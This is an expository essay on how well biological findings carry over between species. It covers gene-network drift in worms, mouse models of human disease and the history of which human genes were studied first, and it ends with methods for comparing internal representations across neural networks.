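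*C. angaria* has no *med* or *end* genes. A different transcription factor, ELT-3, performs their function. *C. elegans* also has ELT-3, but uses it mainly in the skin and develops normally without it.

The proteins are still largely interchangeable. Broitman-Maduro and Maduro's group took *C. elegans* worms that lacked *end-1*, *end-3*, *elt-7* (a partial backup for *elt-2*) and *elt-2*, and gave them the *C. angaria* versions of ELT-3 and ELT-2. They attached the ELT-3 gene to the control region of *end-3* so that it was active in the right cell at the right time. About half of the worms became fully viable. In this case, the proteins and the finding that the gut descends from E transfer well between species, but the regulatory connections between the genes do not.

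### How common system drift is

McColgan and DiFrisco describe two ways drift can happen. If a trait has a backup mechanism, a lineage can lose the original mechanism without harm. Alternatively, selection may alter a gene because of its effect on one trait and disrupt a second trait, which further mutations then restore.

The segments that become an animal's backbone form in time with a molecular clock, a set of genes whose activity rises and falls. Krol and colleagues identified between 40 and 100 such genes in each of the mouse, chicken and zebrafish. Only the orthologs of *Hes1* and *Hes5* cycled in all three species, although the same three signalling pathways were at work in each.

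McColgan and DiFrisco suspect that drift is pervasive but acknowledge that its frequency is unknown. A list of striking examples can't show how often biologists would have found no drift. The closest thing to a count in their review comes from Verster and colleagues, who suppressed 1,333 genes one at a time in both *C. elegans* and *C. briggsae*. The effects differed between the two species for 679 genes, about half, and stricter checks left 91 (7 percent) whose functions had very probably changed. The researchers had chosen genes already known to have a visible effect in *C. elegans*, so neither percentage applies to the genome as a whole.

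This screen used the same test for all genes, so it is also good evidence on whether some kinds are more conserved than others. Transcription factors and recently evolved genes were more common among the 91 than genes for the cell's core machinery.

Nobody can watch a network of genes drift for thousands of generations, so van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans (2026) simulated it in *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development*. A meristem is a growing tip of a plant that contains stem cells. Each simulated plant had a genome of transcription factor genes and attachment sites, which determined where in the tip each gene was active. Plants were more likely to reproduce if two particular genes were active in the right places. The researchers simulated 20 populations of 1,000 plants for 50,000 generations, and 15 populations evolved a good version of this pattern.

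Most connections between genes lasted a few hundred to a few thousand generations. A few lasted more than 5,000, and these tended to be the ones the pattern depended on. The researchers then copied the best populations and let the copies evolve separately for another 50,000 generations. The pattern stayed the same, but even long-lasting connections gradually disappeared.

For about 60,000 generations, for example, the plants in one population needed gene 0 to activate gene 8. Then gene 5 also began activating gene 8, so the old connection became less important, and the plants eventually lost it without much harm. In a sister population, the old connection remained essential. A biologist who studied only the sister population would have had good reason to call the connection indispensable.

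The simulation shows that a network can replace an essential connection, but how fast the network drifts depends on the model's assumptions. Twelve of the fourteen genes were free to have any pattern of activity. Drift continued when the researchers left only six genes free, but an earlier model by Johnson and Porter, with less flexible connections, produced no drift when selection only kept the trait constant. The simulated populations of 1,000 were also small, and McColgan and DiFrisco expect harmless changes to accumulate faster in small populations because selection is weaker there.

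Van der Jagt and colleagues also compared DNA from six flowering plants and found 1,658 conserved stretches near a family of genes that help shape flowers. Only three occurred in all six species, while 366 occurred in all four members of the cabbage family. Some pairs of genes shared none of these stretches but were still active in very similar patterns. Drift would produce this result, but conserved stretches are an imperfect guide to control regions, and the activity data covered whole organs, so they could not show where in a meristem each gene was active.

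### Many circuits with one rhythm

The same trait can have different causes even within a species. In crabs and lobsters, a small circuit of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the stomach. Three types of neuron in the circuit fire in bursts, always in the same order.

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder asked how precisely an animal must tune this circuit. They modeled it as three neurons connected by seven synapses. They made five or six versions of each neuron, gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

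About four million of these circuits (20 percent) produced the right kind of rhythm, and roughly 450,000 (2 percent) also matched the timing measured in real lobsters. The circuits that worked were very different from one another, and some with almost identical rhythms had quite different synapses and neurons.

Later simulations showed similar variety. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a small set of simulated circuits whose neurons all fired in the same order, even though seven of the circuits' 15 settings each varied over more than 94 percent of the allowed range.

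*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a general reason why different circuits can produce the same rhythm. A circuit has many more settings than its rhythm has measurable properties, so many combinations of settings must give the same result. The differences in settings are hidden under normal conditions, but they can show up when something, such as an injected current, disturbs the circuit.

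The worms' guts also look alike until researchers remove POP-1. The gut and the rhythm are both more stable than the wiring that produces them, so conservation doesn't simply weaken with each step from molecules to the whole animal. The response to a disturbance varies more, and medical researchers usually want to know about that response, since a harmful mutation or a drug is a disturbance too.

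### Genes that people need and mice can lose

Mice are the most widely used stand-ins for people, but the two species often respond differently to the loss of a gene. Liao and Zhang (2008), whose study McColgan and DiFrisco discuss, looked at genes that are essential in people, meaning that losing one causes infertility or death before puberty. More than 20 percent of these genes were not essential in mice. Spare copies from gene duplication did not explain the difference. McColgan and DiFrisco think system drift may be partly responsible.

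People without a working *HPRT* gene develop Lesch–Nyhan syndrome, a severe disorder of the nervous system, and faults in *DMD* cause Duchenne muscular dystrophy. According to *Phenotype Ontologies and Cross-Species Analysis for Translational Research*, faults in the same genes don't have strong effects in mice.

*One Disorder, Two Brains*, a review of epilepsy research, suggests how such differences can arise. One faulty copy of the gene *GRIN2A* can cause severe epilepsy in people, but mice have spontaneous seizures only if both copies are faulty. The gene makes part of a receptor that replaces an earlier version as the brain matures. This replacement is quick in mice but takes years in people, which may give the fault more time to do damage. Mice with a fault in a related gene, *GRIN2D*, do have seizures, but ketamine causes seizures in these mice and suppresses seizures in patients. Part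 of that contrast may come from how the experiments were done.

### Two readings of the same blood samples

The best-known dispute about mice as models concerns inflammation, the body's reaction to injury and infection. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2013), Seok, Warren and colleagues compared gene activity in white blood cells from people and mice. The human samples came from 167 patients with serious injuries, 244 with burns, and four healthy volunteers who had received a small dose of endotoxin, a bacterial poison. For each condition, 16 mice received a similar injury, burn or dose of endotoxin, and another 16 served as controls.

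Seok and colleagues selected 4,918 genes that had orthologs in mice and whose activity at least doubled or halved in the human subjects. They measured agreement with R², which is 1 when the changes in two groups line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Between injured patients and burned patients, R² was 0.91, and 97 percent of the genes changed in the same direction. Between people and mice, R² was never above 0.09, and 47 to 63 percent of the genes changed in the same direction, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

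Takao and Miyakawa (2015) reanalysed the same data in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* and reached the opposite conclusion. They found correlations of 0.43 to 0.68 between mice and people, with 77 to 93 percent of genes changing in the same direction. They blamed Seok and colleagues' result on "inappropriately biased methodologies" (quoted in the blog post *Pick one*, 2014).

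Part of the gap arises because Seok and colleagues reported squared correlations. An R² of 0.08 corresponds to a correlation (R) of 0.28. The Hospitalist gives a fairer comparison by using the same kind of correlation for both. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.28 in the original analysis of burns and from 0.36 to 0.59 in the new one.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the choice of genes. Seok and colleagues included every gene that changed in people, whether or not it changed in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa kept only genes that changed clearly in both species. *Concordant and discordant gene expression patterns in mouse strains identify best-fit animal*, a study of mouse models of tuberculosis, also attributes the higher correlation to these cutoffs.

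An invented example shows how both results can be right. Suppose 100 genes change in patients, but only 20 of them respond in mice, 16 in the same direction as in people. The other 80 fluctuate randomly in mice, so about 40 will match the human direction by chance. The two species then agree on about 56 percent of all 100 genes, which is close to chance, but on 80 percent of the 20 genes that respond in both.

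Takao and Miyakawa's result is good evidence that mice and people share part of their inflammatory response, because choosing genes that change in both species does not force them to change in the same direction. But a researcher with only mouse data can't make that selection, since it requires knowing which genes change in people. Seok and colleagues also started from the genes that responded in mice, which is closer to how researchers use a mouse model, and R² was still at most 0.22. Their pessimism therefore seems better supported when it comes to predicting human responses from mouse data alone.

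Some of the mismatch may come from the experiments rather than the species. The patients' burns covered a median of 53 percent of their skin, compared with 25 percent for the mice. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs of improving translational medical research* also questions the comparison of a varied group of people with a single, genetically uniform strain of mouse.

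However, mice and humans differ in ways that matter for treatment. The genes reacted within about 6 to 12 hours in both species, but their activity recovered within four days in mice and took one to six months or more in patients. Mice also tolerate endotoxin far better. The lethal dose for most mouse strains is 5 to 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while a dose hundreds of thousands of times smaller can send a person into shock.

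Seok and colleagues note that nearly 150 clinical trials had tested drugs to block inflammation in critically ill patients, and that all had failed. Their results suggest that poor mouse models contributed to these failures, but can't show how many trials failed for other reasons, such as giving a drug too late.

### From animal results to approved treatments

Inflammation is an unusually bad case. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen and colleagues, 2024) measured success more broadly, combining 122 reviews that covered 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Half of the treatments tested in animals went on to some kind of human study, 40 percent reached a randomised trial, and only 5 percent won regulatory approval.

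Animal results didn't necessarily mislead researchers about the 95 percent of treatments that weren't approved. Companies also abandon treatments because of cost or side effects, and some treatments may still be approved, since approval typically took about ten years. Among treatments tested in both animals and people, positive results agreed 86 percent of the time.

The 86 percent figure has a similar limitation to Takao and Miyakawa's correlations, because it covers only treatments that someone thought promising enough to try in people. Early human studies are also often small and loosely controlled, so a positive result in one doesn't show that a treatment works. The low approval rate could mean that many positive findings in both animals and people were unreliable.

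### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers need a way to tell which animal models are good guides to how a process works in people. They can compare the animal with people, but a thorough comparison requires already understanding the process in people, in which case they would hardly need the animal. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

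To improve mouse models, Seok and colleagues propose that researchers first describe a disease in patients at the level of genes, then judge a mouse model by how well it reproduces that description. This would probably produce better models, but researchers would first have to learn from patients much of what they hoped to learn from the mouse.

Steel replies that researchers can work out a mechanism step by step in the animal, use general biological knowledge to identify the stages where people are most likely to differ, and compare only those. If any difference at an early stage would have to show up at a later one, comparing the later stage may be enough. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but has much less effect in mice. Researchers could compare how the livers of rats, mice and people process the poison without causing cancer in people. The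 human liver turned out to be more like the rat's than the mouse's.

The worm gut is a good test of this reply, since biologists now know how several species make it. Suppose a researcher knows the relay in *C. elegans* and wants to know how *C. angaria* makes its gut. A search of the *C. angaria* genome shows that it has *elt-2* but lacks the *med* and *end* genes, so the early stages must differ. The researcher can therefore concentrate on whatever switches *elt-2* on.

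This is roughly what happened with *C. angaria*. It has just three other genes of the right type, so Broitman-Maduro and Maduro's group had few likely candidates to test. Only *elt-3* was active in the E cell at the right time, and without it the worms made no gut. Working out the relay in *C. elegans* had taken more than two decades, but finding its counterpart in *C. angaria* took a few well-chosen experiments. Steel is right in this case that limited knowledge of the target can be enough.

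*C. briggsae* is a harder test because it has all the same genes, and those that researchers moved into *C. elegans* worked there. Researchers would have had little reason to expect POP-1 to act differently, yet removing it has opposite effects in the two species. Comparing only the last stage wouldn't have revealed the difference either, because both species switch on *elt-2* and grow a normal gut. Biologists discovered the difference by removing POP-1 in *C. briggsae*, and only later connected it to the number of MED attachment sites.

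So Steel's method works when researchers already understand a mechanism stage by stage and have some independent sign of where two species differ, such as a missing gene. Inflammation involves thousands of genes, and researchers found one of the clearest differences between mice and people, the time they take to recover, only after taking blood from hundreds of patients for up to a year.

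## How much reuse across species has sped up biology

After finding something in an animal, biologists usually have to check whether it holds in people, and sometimes it doesn't. A simple model, devised for this comparison and not taken from the literature, illustrates how much work reuse can save despite these checks and failures.

### What reuse can save

Suppose biologists want to know the function of a gene in each of N species. Working it out from scratch costs c per species, so studying every species separately costs N·c. Alternatively, they can work it out once and check the answer in the other N − 1 species, at a cost of v per check. A share s of findings carries over. When a finding doesn't, the biologists have to pay c again for that species. On average, the total cost with reuse is

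c + (N − 1)(v + (1 − s)c)

and dividing N·c by this total gives

speed-up = N / (1 + (N − 1)((1 − s) + v/c))

If a discovery takes 100 units of work and a check takes 10 (v/c = 0.1), making the discovery separately in each of ten species takes 1,000 units. If 90 percent of findings carry over, reuse cuts the total to 280 units, a speed-up of about 3.6. If only half carry over, the total is 640 units and the speed-up is about 1.6. Adding more species raises the speed-up, but never above 5 in the first case or 1.7 in the second.

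Reuse also speeds up biology only when checks take little work compared with discoveries. When v/c equals s, the speed-up is exactly 1, so there is no gain. For example, if half of all findings carry over and a check takes half as much work as a discovery, biologists might as well start afresh in every species.

The model treats all findings as equally valuable and equally hard to make, and it assumes that checks never give the wrong answer. It leaves out tools, such as mutant strains, that make later discoveries easier, as well as other influences on pace, such as the number of researchers and how many experiments they can run at once. It also counts only findings that start in the first species, so it excludes anything peculiar to the others.

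Biologists also rarely care about all N species equally. If they only want to know about people and can make the discovery in yeast with effort a, reuse saves effort when a + v is less than s·c, where c is now the effort of studying people directly. This condition is often easy to meet because c can be enormous. For example, researchers can't delete a gene from a person to see what happens.

There are no good estimates of s, v and c for biology as a whole. As a crude indicator, 62 percent of the functions in the 2025 compendium of human genes are inferred from related genes, so the list is about 2.6 times as long as it would be if it included only functions found by experiments on the human genes themselves. This probably overstates the gain, because biologists would have spent more time on human genes if they couldn't study yeast and mice.

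### When biologists found each human gene

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) looked for the influence of model organisms in the publication record. They combined 36 sources of data on human protein-coding genes and described each gene by 430 features, such as its length, how much RNA and protein cells make from it, and how well cells and people tolerate damage to it. All 430 features were available for 12,948 genes.

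The researchers trained a program to predict from these features how many papers had covered each gene and in what year the first one appeared. Their method, gradient boosting, adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained the program on 90 percent of the genes and tested it on the rest, repeating this at least 400 times with different random splits. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the program puts the genes in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one.

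They then gave the program extra information, including publication dates and counts for homologous genes in model organisms:

| Information given to the program | Correlation for year of first report | Correlation for number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| The 430 features | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Features and the year of the human gene's first report | – | 0.75 |
| Features and the years of first reports on homologous genes | 0.71 | 0.81 |
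| Features and the number of papers on homologous genes | – | 0.87 |

Adding the dates of first reports on homologous genes raised the correlation for the date of a human gene's own first report from 0.48 to 0.71. The share of the variation in rank that the program could account for (the square of the correlation) rose from about 23 to 50 percent. The dates from other species also predicted the number of papers on a human gene better than the date of that gene's own first report did.

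Genes that were studied early seem to keep getting more attention. Biologists had reported only 16 percent of human genes by 1991, but those genes accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015. Stoeger and colleagues also found that in gene families with numbered names, such as AKT1 and AKT2, the first member had more papers than the second, although the two are close relatives. Human genes with no homolog in another species had significantly fewer papers than the rest.

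The share of genes that had received focused studies of their own was growing steadily. Extending that trend, Stoeger and colleagues estimated that biologists would need at least five more decades to study all human genes sufficiently. Most genes have already been mentioned in a paper, but many have had little attention since. Stoeger and Amaral (2022), in *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes are substantially different*, found that by 2018, 86 percent of human genes had appeared in the title or abstract of at least one paper, but fewer than half appeared in any given year.

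### Did research on other species cause this?

The correlations alone can't establish Stoeger and colleagues' conclusion that their results demonstrate the impact of model organisms on knowledge of human biology. If a new technique made a protein easy to isolate, biologists might have found the mouse and human genes for it in the same year without either discovery helping the other. They could also have found the human gene first and then looked for it in mice. The number of papers is even harder to interpret, because biologists study a mouse gene more when its human homolog matters in disease.

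The data also had gaps that may have helped the program. When a human gene had no homolog, or nobody had published on the homolog, the researchers entered −1 in place of a year. Some of the improvement from 0.48 to 0.71 may therefore come from knowing whether a studied homolog exists, rather than from knowing the year.

Genes with homologs in many species also tend to be easier to study for other reasons. Cells often make a lot of their products, and losing such a gene often does obvious harm. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, compared the 500 most-studied human genes with 500 drawn at random from the less-studied half. The typical gene in the most-studied group was about four times as active across the body's tissues. Its protein had also changed more slowly since the human and macaque lineages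 separated, which suggests that changes to it do more harm.

The researchers then modelled the number of papers on each of 17,353 genes using the gene's activity, evolutionary age and tissue specificity. Age matters because young genes have no homologs in distant species such as yeast. An increase of one standard deviation in activity was associated with about 60 percent more papers, while being one standard deviation younger was associated with about 17 percent fewer. Activity therefore predicted the number of papers better than age did. The 500 most-studied genes were younger, on average, than a random sample of other genes from the better-studied half. Many of the most famous, such as TP53 and EGFR, are known for their roles in cancer.

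This is a serious alternative explanation, but Stoeger and colleagues had partly allowed for it. Their original 430 features already included measures of activity and sensitivity to mutation, and the dates from other species still improved the predictions a great deal. Differences that the features didn't capture could still account for the improvement.

Citations are better evidence about direction, because biologists can generally cite only work that already exists. Papers that reported a new human gene were unusually likely to cite research on nonhuman genes. Of these citations, 37 percent were to research on mouse genes, 22 percent to research on fruit fly genes and 10 percent to research on baker's yeast genes. Biologists found the human gene CDK1, for example, through the yeast gene cdc2.

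*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why earlier knowledge matters so much. It examines experiments that survey thousands of genes at once, including 148 studies of changes in gene activity. Those 148 studies found changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts named only 161. Few genes fit in a title or abstract, but the 161 were much better studied than the rest, while the full set of 18,295 had received about as much attention as human genes in general.

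Neglected genes therefore turned up in experiments, but researchers passed over them when writing up the results. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 factors that might influence this choice and found that 33 were associated with it in at least one type of experiment. The most informative numerical factor was the number of existing articles on the gene. A well-studied homolog in flies or yeast could plausibly also give researchers a head start, but the analysis is correlational and doesn't test this.

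The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) describes the nearest thing to an experiment on this question. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements with the chemical company DuPont that made two kinds of genetically engineered mice much cheaper and easier for academics to use. Mice made by a third, more common method were unaffected, so they served as a comparison.

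Fiona Murray and colleagues tracked the papers that cited the original descriptions of 2,171 engineered mice. After agreements made some of these mice more accessible, research on them spread into new topics, and most of the additional citations came from scientists who had not worked with those mice before. Research on the comparison mice, which the agreements did not cover, continued to narrow. This is good evidence that access to a model organism changes what biologists study, but it doesn't show how many of the resulting findings held in people.

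Research on other species therefore probably led scientists to discover many human genes sooner. Nobody can say how much sooner, because a correlation of 0.71 can't be converted into years.

### Genes with no counterpart in a mouse

If biologists prefer genes they already know from other species, they will tend to neglect whatever is specific to humans. Funding could reinforce this. Stoeger and colleagues used the features and the dates from other species to predict how much the National Institutes of Health had spent on each gene, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with actual spending. Predictions based on known links between genes and diseases alone had a correlation of only 0.43.

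Some human genes arose from stretches of DNA that previously coded for no protein, rather than from older genes. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Evolution's Gamble* (2025), a team led by Li Chuanyun identified 37 such genes that exist only in humans and their closest ape relatives. Most are normally active only in the brain and testes during early development. Nearly half became active in tumours, and in laboratory tests 57 percent of them made tumour cells multiply. An Ni, another senior member of the team, says cancer researchers had missed these genes because standard model organisms lack them and databases had wrongly labelled them as DNA that makes no protein.

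The review *De Novo Genes* describes a similar case, the gene NCYM, which occurs only in humans, so biologists could not have found it by studying mice. Its protein stabilises another protein, MYC, and promotes neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer.

Thirty-seven genes is a tiny share of the roughly 20,000 in the human genome. Recent duplicates are a larger group. Soto and colleagues identified 213 gene families with human-specific duplications in *Human-specific gene expansions contribute to brain evolution* (2025). From these families they picked out 362 paralogs that were active in the brain and present in every modern human genome they tested. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* lists four such families, including NOTCH2NL and SRGAP2C, that researchers have linked to the growth of the frontal cortex in humans.

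These duplicates do have relatives in other species, so a lack of homologs can't be the whole reason for their neglect. Studying mice may help show what the ancestral gene did, but not how the extra human copies have changed since. The copies were also hard to tell apart until recently. Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, which a program then has to put in order. UC Davis' *Finding Human Brain Genes in Duplicated DNA* compares this to rebuilding a book from torn pages when the only words to match them by are "and" and "the". So earlier genome-wide searches for disease mutations missed some in these regions, UC Davis reports.

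### A knockout mouse for every gene

Stoeger and colleagues found, however, that the homologs of unstudied human genes were generally unstudied in model organisms too. Brown and Lad (2019), in *The dark genome and pleiotropy*, argue that the remedy is to study every gene in a model organism, whether or not it already interests anyone. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium aims to do this in mice. Its laboratories switch off one gene at a time and give the resulting "knockout" mice a standard set of tests. Brown and Lad, who both work at a participating centre, report that over 90 percent of the links found between genes and traits were new.

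The programme also gives a rough idea of how often mouse findings carry over to people. By December 2023, mice for 8,707 genes had entered testing. *Computational identification of disease models through cross-species phenotype comparison* (Cacheiro, Pava and colleagues, 2024) compared the mice's abnormalities with the symptoms of people with inherited faults in the same gene. Of the 2,400 genes with enough data from both mice and people, 1,311 (55 percent) gave at least a partial match.

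That is close to the s = 0.5 of the less favourable example in the cost model, but the standard was lenient. One matching abnormality was enough, and the average match scored only 32 out of 100. On the other hand, some mice had not finished their tests, and deleting a gene is not the same as carrying a patient's particular mutation. The share of findings that carry over depends heavily on what researchers count as a success.

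Cacheiro and colleagues also looked for discoveries about human disease that had used the programme's data, mice or cells. They found such discoveries for 109 genes, made over more than a decade. For 77 of these genes, the programme had helped link the gene to a disease, and for the other 32 it had helped explain how the disease works.

Between March 2019 and December 2023, the number of genes in the consortium's analysis with a known link to an inherited disease rose from 4,166 to 4,986. Even if all 77 discoveries had come in those years, they would make up less than a tenth of the increase. The 77 discoveries come from only one mouse research programme, and counting them leaves out less direct benefits. Wilson, Bülbül Ataç and colleagues (2025), in *International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium*, report that more than 8,000 papers rely on the consortium's data or materials.

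Many mouse findings also still lack a human counterpart. *Strategies to Uplift Novel Mendelian Gene Discovery for Improved Clinical Outcomes* (2021) cites an analysis of more than 10,000 mouse genes with a known, non-lethal effect. For 72 percent of them, nobody had yet linked the human ortholog to an inherited single-gene disorder. Some of these genes may cause no such disorder in people. For the others, researchers have to find patients who carry a fault in the gene. Those patients may be extremely rare, and the systematic knockouts that made discoveries in mice easier don't help to find them.

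## How the insides of two networks are compared

When researchers learn what a mouse gene does, they usually know which human gene to examine next, because the two sequences line up. Researchers who find a feature in one neural network can't locate its counterpart in another the same way. The closest thing a network has to a sequence is its list of weights, and two networks can compute exactly the same function with quite different weights.

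### Reordered and rotated neurons

Take the earlier example of a neuron whose weights of 2 and −1 turn activations of 3 and 1 into 5. Swapping the two neurons that supply those activations, or rotating their activations by 90 degrees, makes no difference to the sum as long as the weights change to match:

- original: 2 · 3 + (−1) · 1 = 5
- swapped: (−1) · 1 + 2 · 3 = 5
- rotated: 1 · (−1) + 2 · 3 = 5

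A 90-degree rotation turns the activations (3, 1) into (−1, 3) and the weights (2, −1) into (1, 2), leaving their dot product at 5. Rotating both by any other angle would also preserve the dot product, whatever the input.

Neurons can be swapped in every ordinary layer, and even ten neurons can be put in 3,628,800 orders. Rotation is possible only where no function is applied to each neuron separately. If the layer replaces negative values with zero, the −1 in the rotated version becomes 0 and the sum comes to 6.

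Many networks have places without such a step. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, consider networks whose output is a matrix of weights W times the activations h. For any invertible matrix V,

W · h = (W · V⁻¹) · (V · h)

so training can settle on h or on V · h with no effect on the output. V can rotate the activations, and it can also stretch some directions and shrink others. Transformers, the architecture of most language networks, allow nearly any rotation of the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to.

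*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this lack of a natural correspondence between neurons as a key challenge. Researchers get around this by giving both networks the same inputs, say 1,000 photographs, and recording the activations. This produces two tables, X and Y, with a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron. The rows correspond across the tables even though the columns don't, and one table may have more columns than the other. The result of any comparison therefore depends partly on which photographs the researchers chose.

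### Four ways to compare activations

*Mind over metrics*, an essay by the neuroscientist Alex Williams in The Transmitter, cites a review that found well over 30 similarity measures in use. Some compare how two systems arrange the same inputs, and others test how well one system's activity predicts the other's.

The most literal method matches each neuron in one network with the neuron in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own across the inputs, then averages these correlations to get a score. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect the score, but rotating their activations can lower it. If two neurons vary equally and independently, rotating their activations by 45 degrees lowers each one's best correlation from 1 to 0.71, although the network can still compute the same output.

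Comparing the activations of two networks can make them look much less alike than they are. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of an image network that differed only in their random seed. Pairing individual neurons predicted one copy's activations from another's less well than linear regression, which can combine all the neurons in a layer. Even regression did only moderately well in the middle layers. But when the researchers compared the sums inside each neuron, before the final function φ acted on them, the copies were close to linearly related at every layer.

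Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, doesn't try to match neurons at all. It works out how similar each pair of inputs looks to each network, then compares the two sets of similarities. After subtracting each neuron's average, the usual linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They also showed that several older measures failed to recognise corresponding layers in networks that differed only in seed, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts.

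CKA ignores rotations but not the stretching that V allows. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct data, and none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99, however much data they used. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs trained on enough data reliably reached 0.99. Yamins and Nayebi point out that duplicated neurons also affect the score, since a feature that many neurons carry counts for more.

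Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap asks for much less. For each input i, a program finds the k inputs whose activations are closest to it in network A, does the same in network B, and counts how many appear in both sets:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in network A are also among its ten nearest in network B, the photograph contributes 0.3 to the score. The score doesn't depend on the distances themselves or on anything outside the two sets. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, chose this measure partly because they saw little point in checking whether two networks agree on the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They had also tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, so their choice was not entirely independent of the results.

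Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. A researcher joins the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B with a simple map h, usually a matrix of weights plus constants:

stitched(x) = B_late(h(A_early(x)))

Training adjusts only h, the layer that joins the two networks. If the stitched network performs nearly as well as the originals, their activations at that point are compatible, apart from differences that h can correct. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this method in 2015. Huh and colleagues report that Lenc and Vedaldi could join a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on Places365, and that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

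A successful stitch can still be misleading. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small image networks a late layer could feed a much earlier layer of another network with high accuracy. They suspect that h produces activations unlike those the receiving layers normally get, but that still lead to the right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) therefore recommends training h to match the receiving network's own activations rather than to do well on the task. Another safeguard, from *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), is to stitch from an untrained network, which shows how much h can learn by itself.

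| Measure | Differences it ignores | Differences that lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Matched neurons | Order; each neuron's scale and average | Rotation; features spread over several neurons |
| CKA | Order; rotation; overall scale | Stretching of some directions |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Order; rotation; overall scale; exact distances | Changes in which inputs are closest |
| Stitching | Anything h can undo or the later layers don't use | Loss of information that the later layers need |

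### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues used such comparisons to support the strongest claim of convergence so far, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They propose that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, the photographs and sentences in the training data are the shadows, and the networks come to represent the world that produced them.

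Their argument resembles that of Yamins and Nayebi, because they expect fewer representations to work for many tasks than for a few. They add that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that training favours simple solutions. They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which networks learn to tell which events occur together. If the training works perfectly, the product of a network's activations for events a and b equals

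log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. This quantity is the same whether a camera or a writer recorded the events, so a vision network and a language network would arrange them identically. The proof requires every recording to capture its event completely, which real photographs and captions do not. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech."

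Their first experiment compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10. Networks that did well on more of 19 other image tasks shared more neighbours with one another than weak networks did. But 60 of the 78 belonged to one family of architectures and had been trained on dozens of datasets, many of them synthetic. Some of the weak networks may have differed from one another because their training data did.

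Another experiment used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The researchers gave the images to vision networks and the captions to language networks, then checked whether each image and its caption had the same neighbours. They compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more closely its results matched those of the vision networks, even though most of the vision networks had been trained without text.

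The best agreement was only about 0.16 out of 1, though that is well above chance for this measure. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences. Chance agreement turned out to be a bigger problem for other measures.

### Chance similarity in wide and deep networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two features of larger networks raise similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common.

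One is width, the number of neurons in a layer. Suppose two layers with d_x and d_y neurons respond to n inputs, and their activations are random and unrelated. Any neuron in one will still have a small accidental covariance with any neuron in the other. If each neuron has a variance of 1, the expected square of that covariance is 1/(n − 1). There are d_x · d_y pairs of neurons, so the expected total, which Gröger and colleagues call the interaction energy, is

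d_x · d_y / (n − 1)

With 1,000 neurons in each layer and 1,001 inputs, that comes to 1,000 rather than zero. CKA divides by the size of each network's own activations, which only reduces the problem. Shi and colleagues give the average score for n randomly paired inputs as √(p_x · p_y)/(n − 1), where p_x and p_y are the layers' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary substantially. Two layers with an effective dimension of 400 would score 0.4 on 1,001 randomly paired inputs.

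Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. In an unrelated network, each of the other n − 1 inputs has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among a given input's k nearest neighbours, so the expected overlap is also k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.01, regardless of the networks' width.

The other feature is depth. Two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs of layers between them, and the highest of 576 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 16, even if every score is due to chance. Gröger and colleagues show that this inflation grows slowly, at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. But larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so an upward trend in scores could come entirely from their size.

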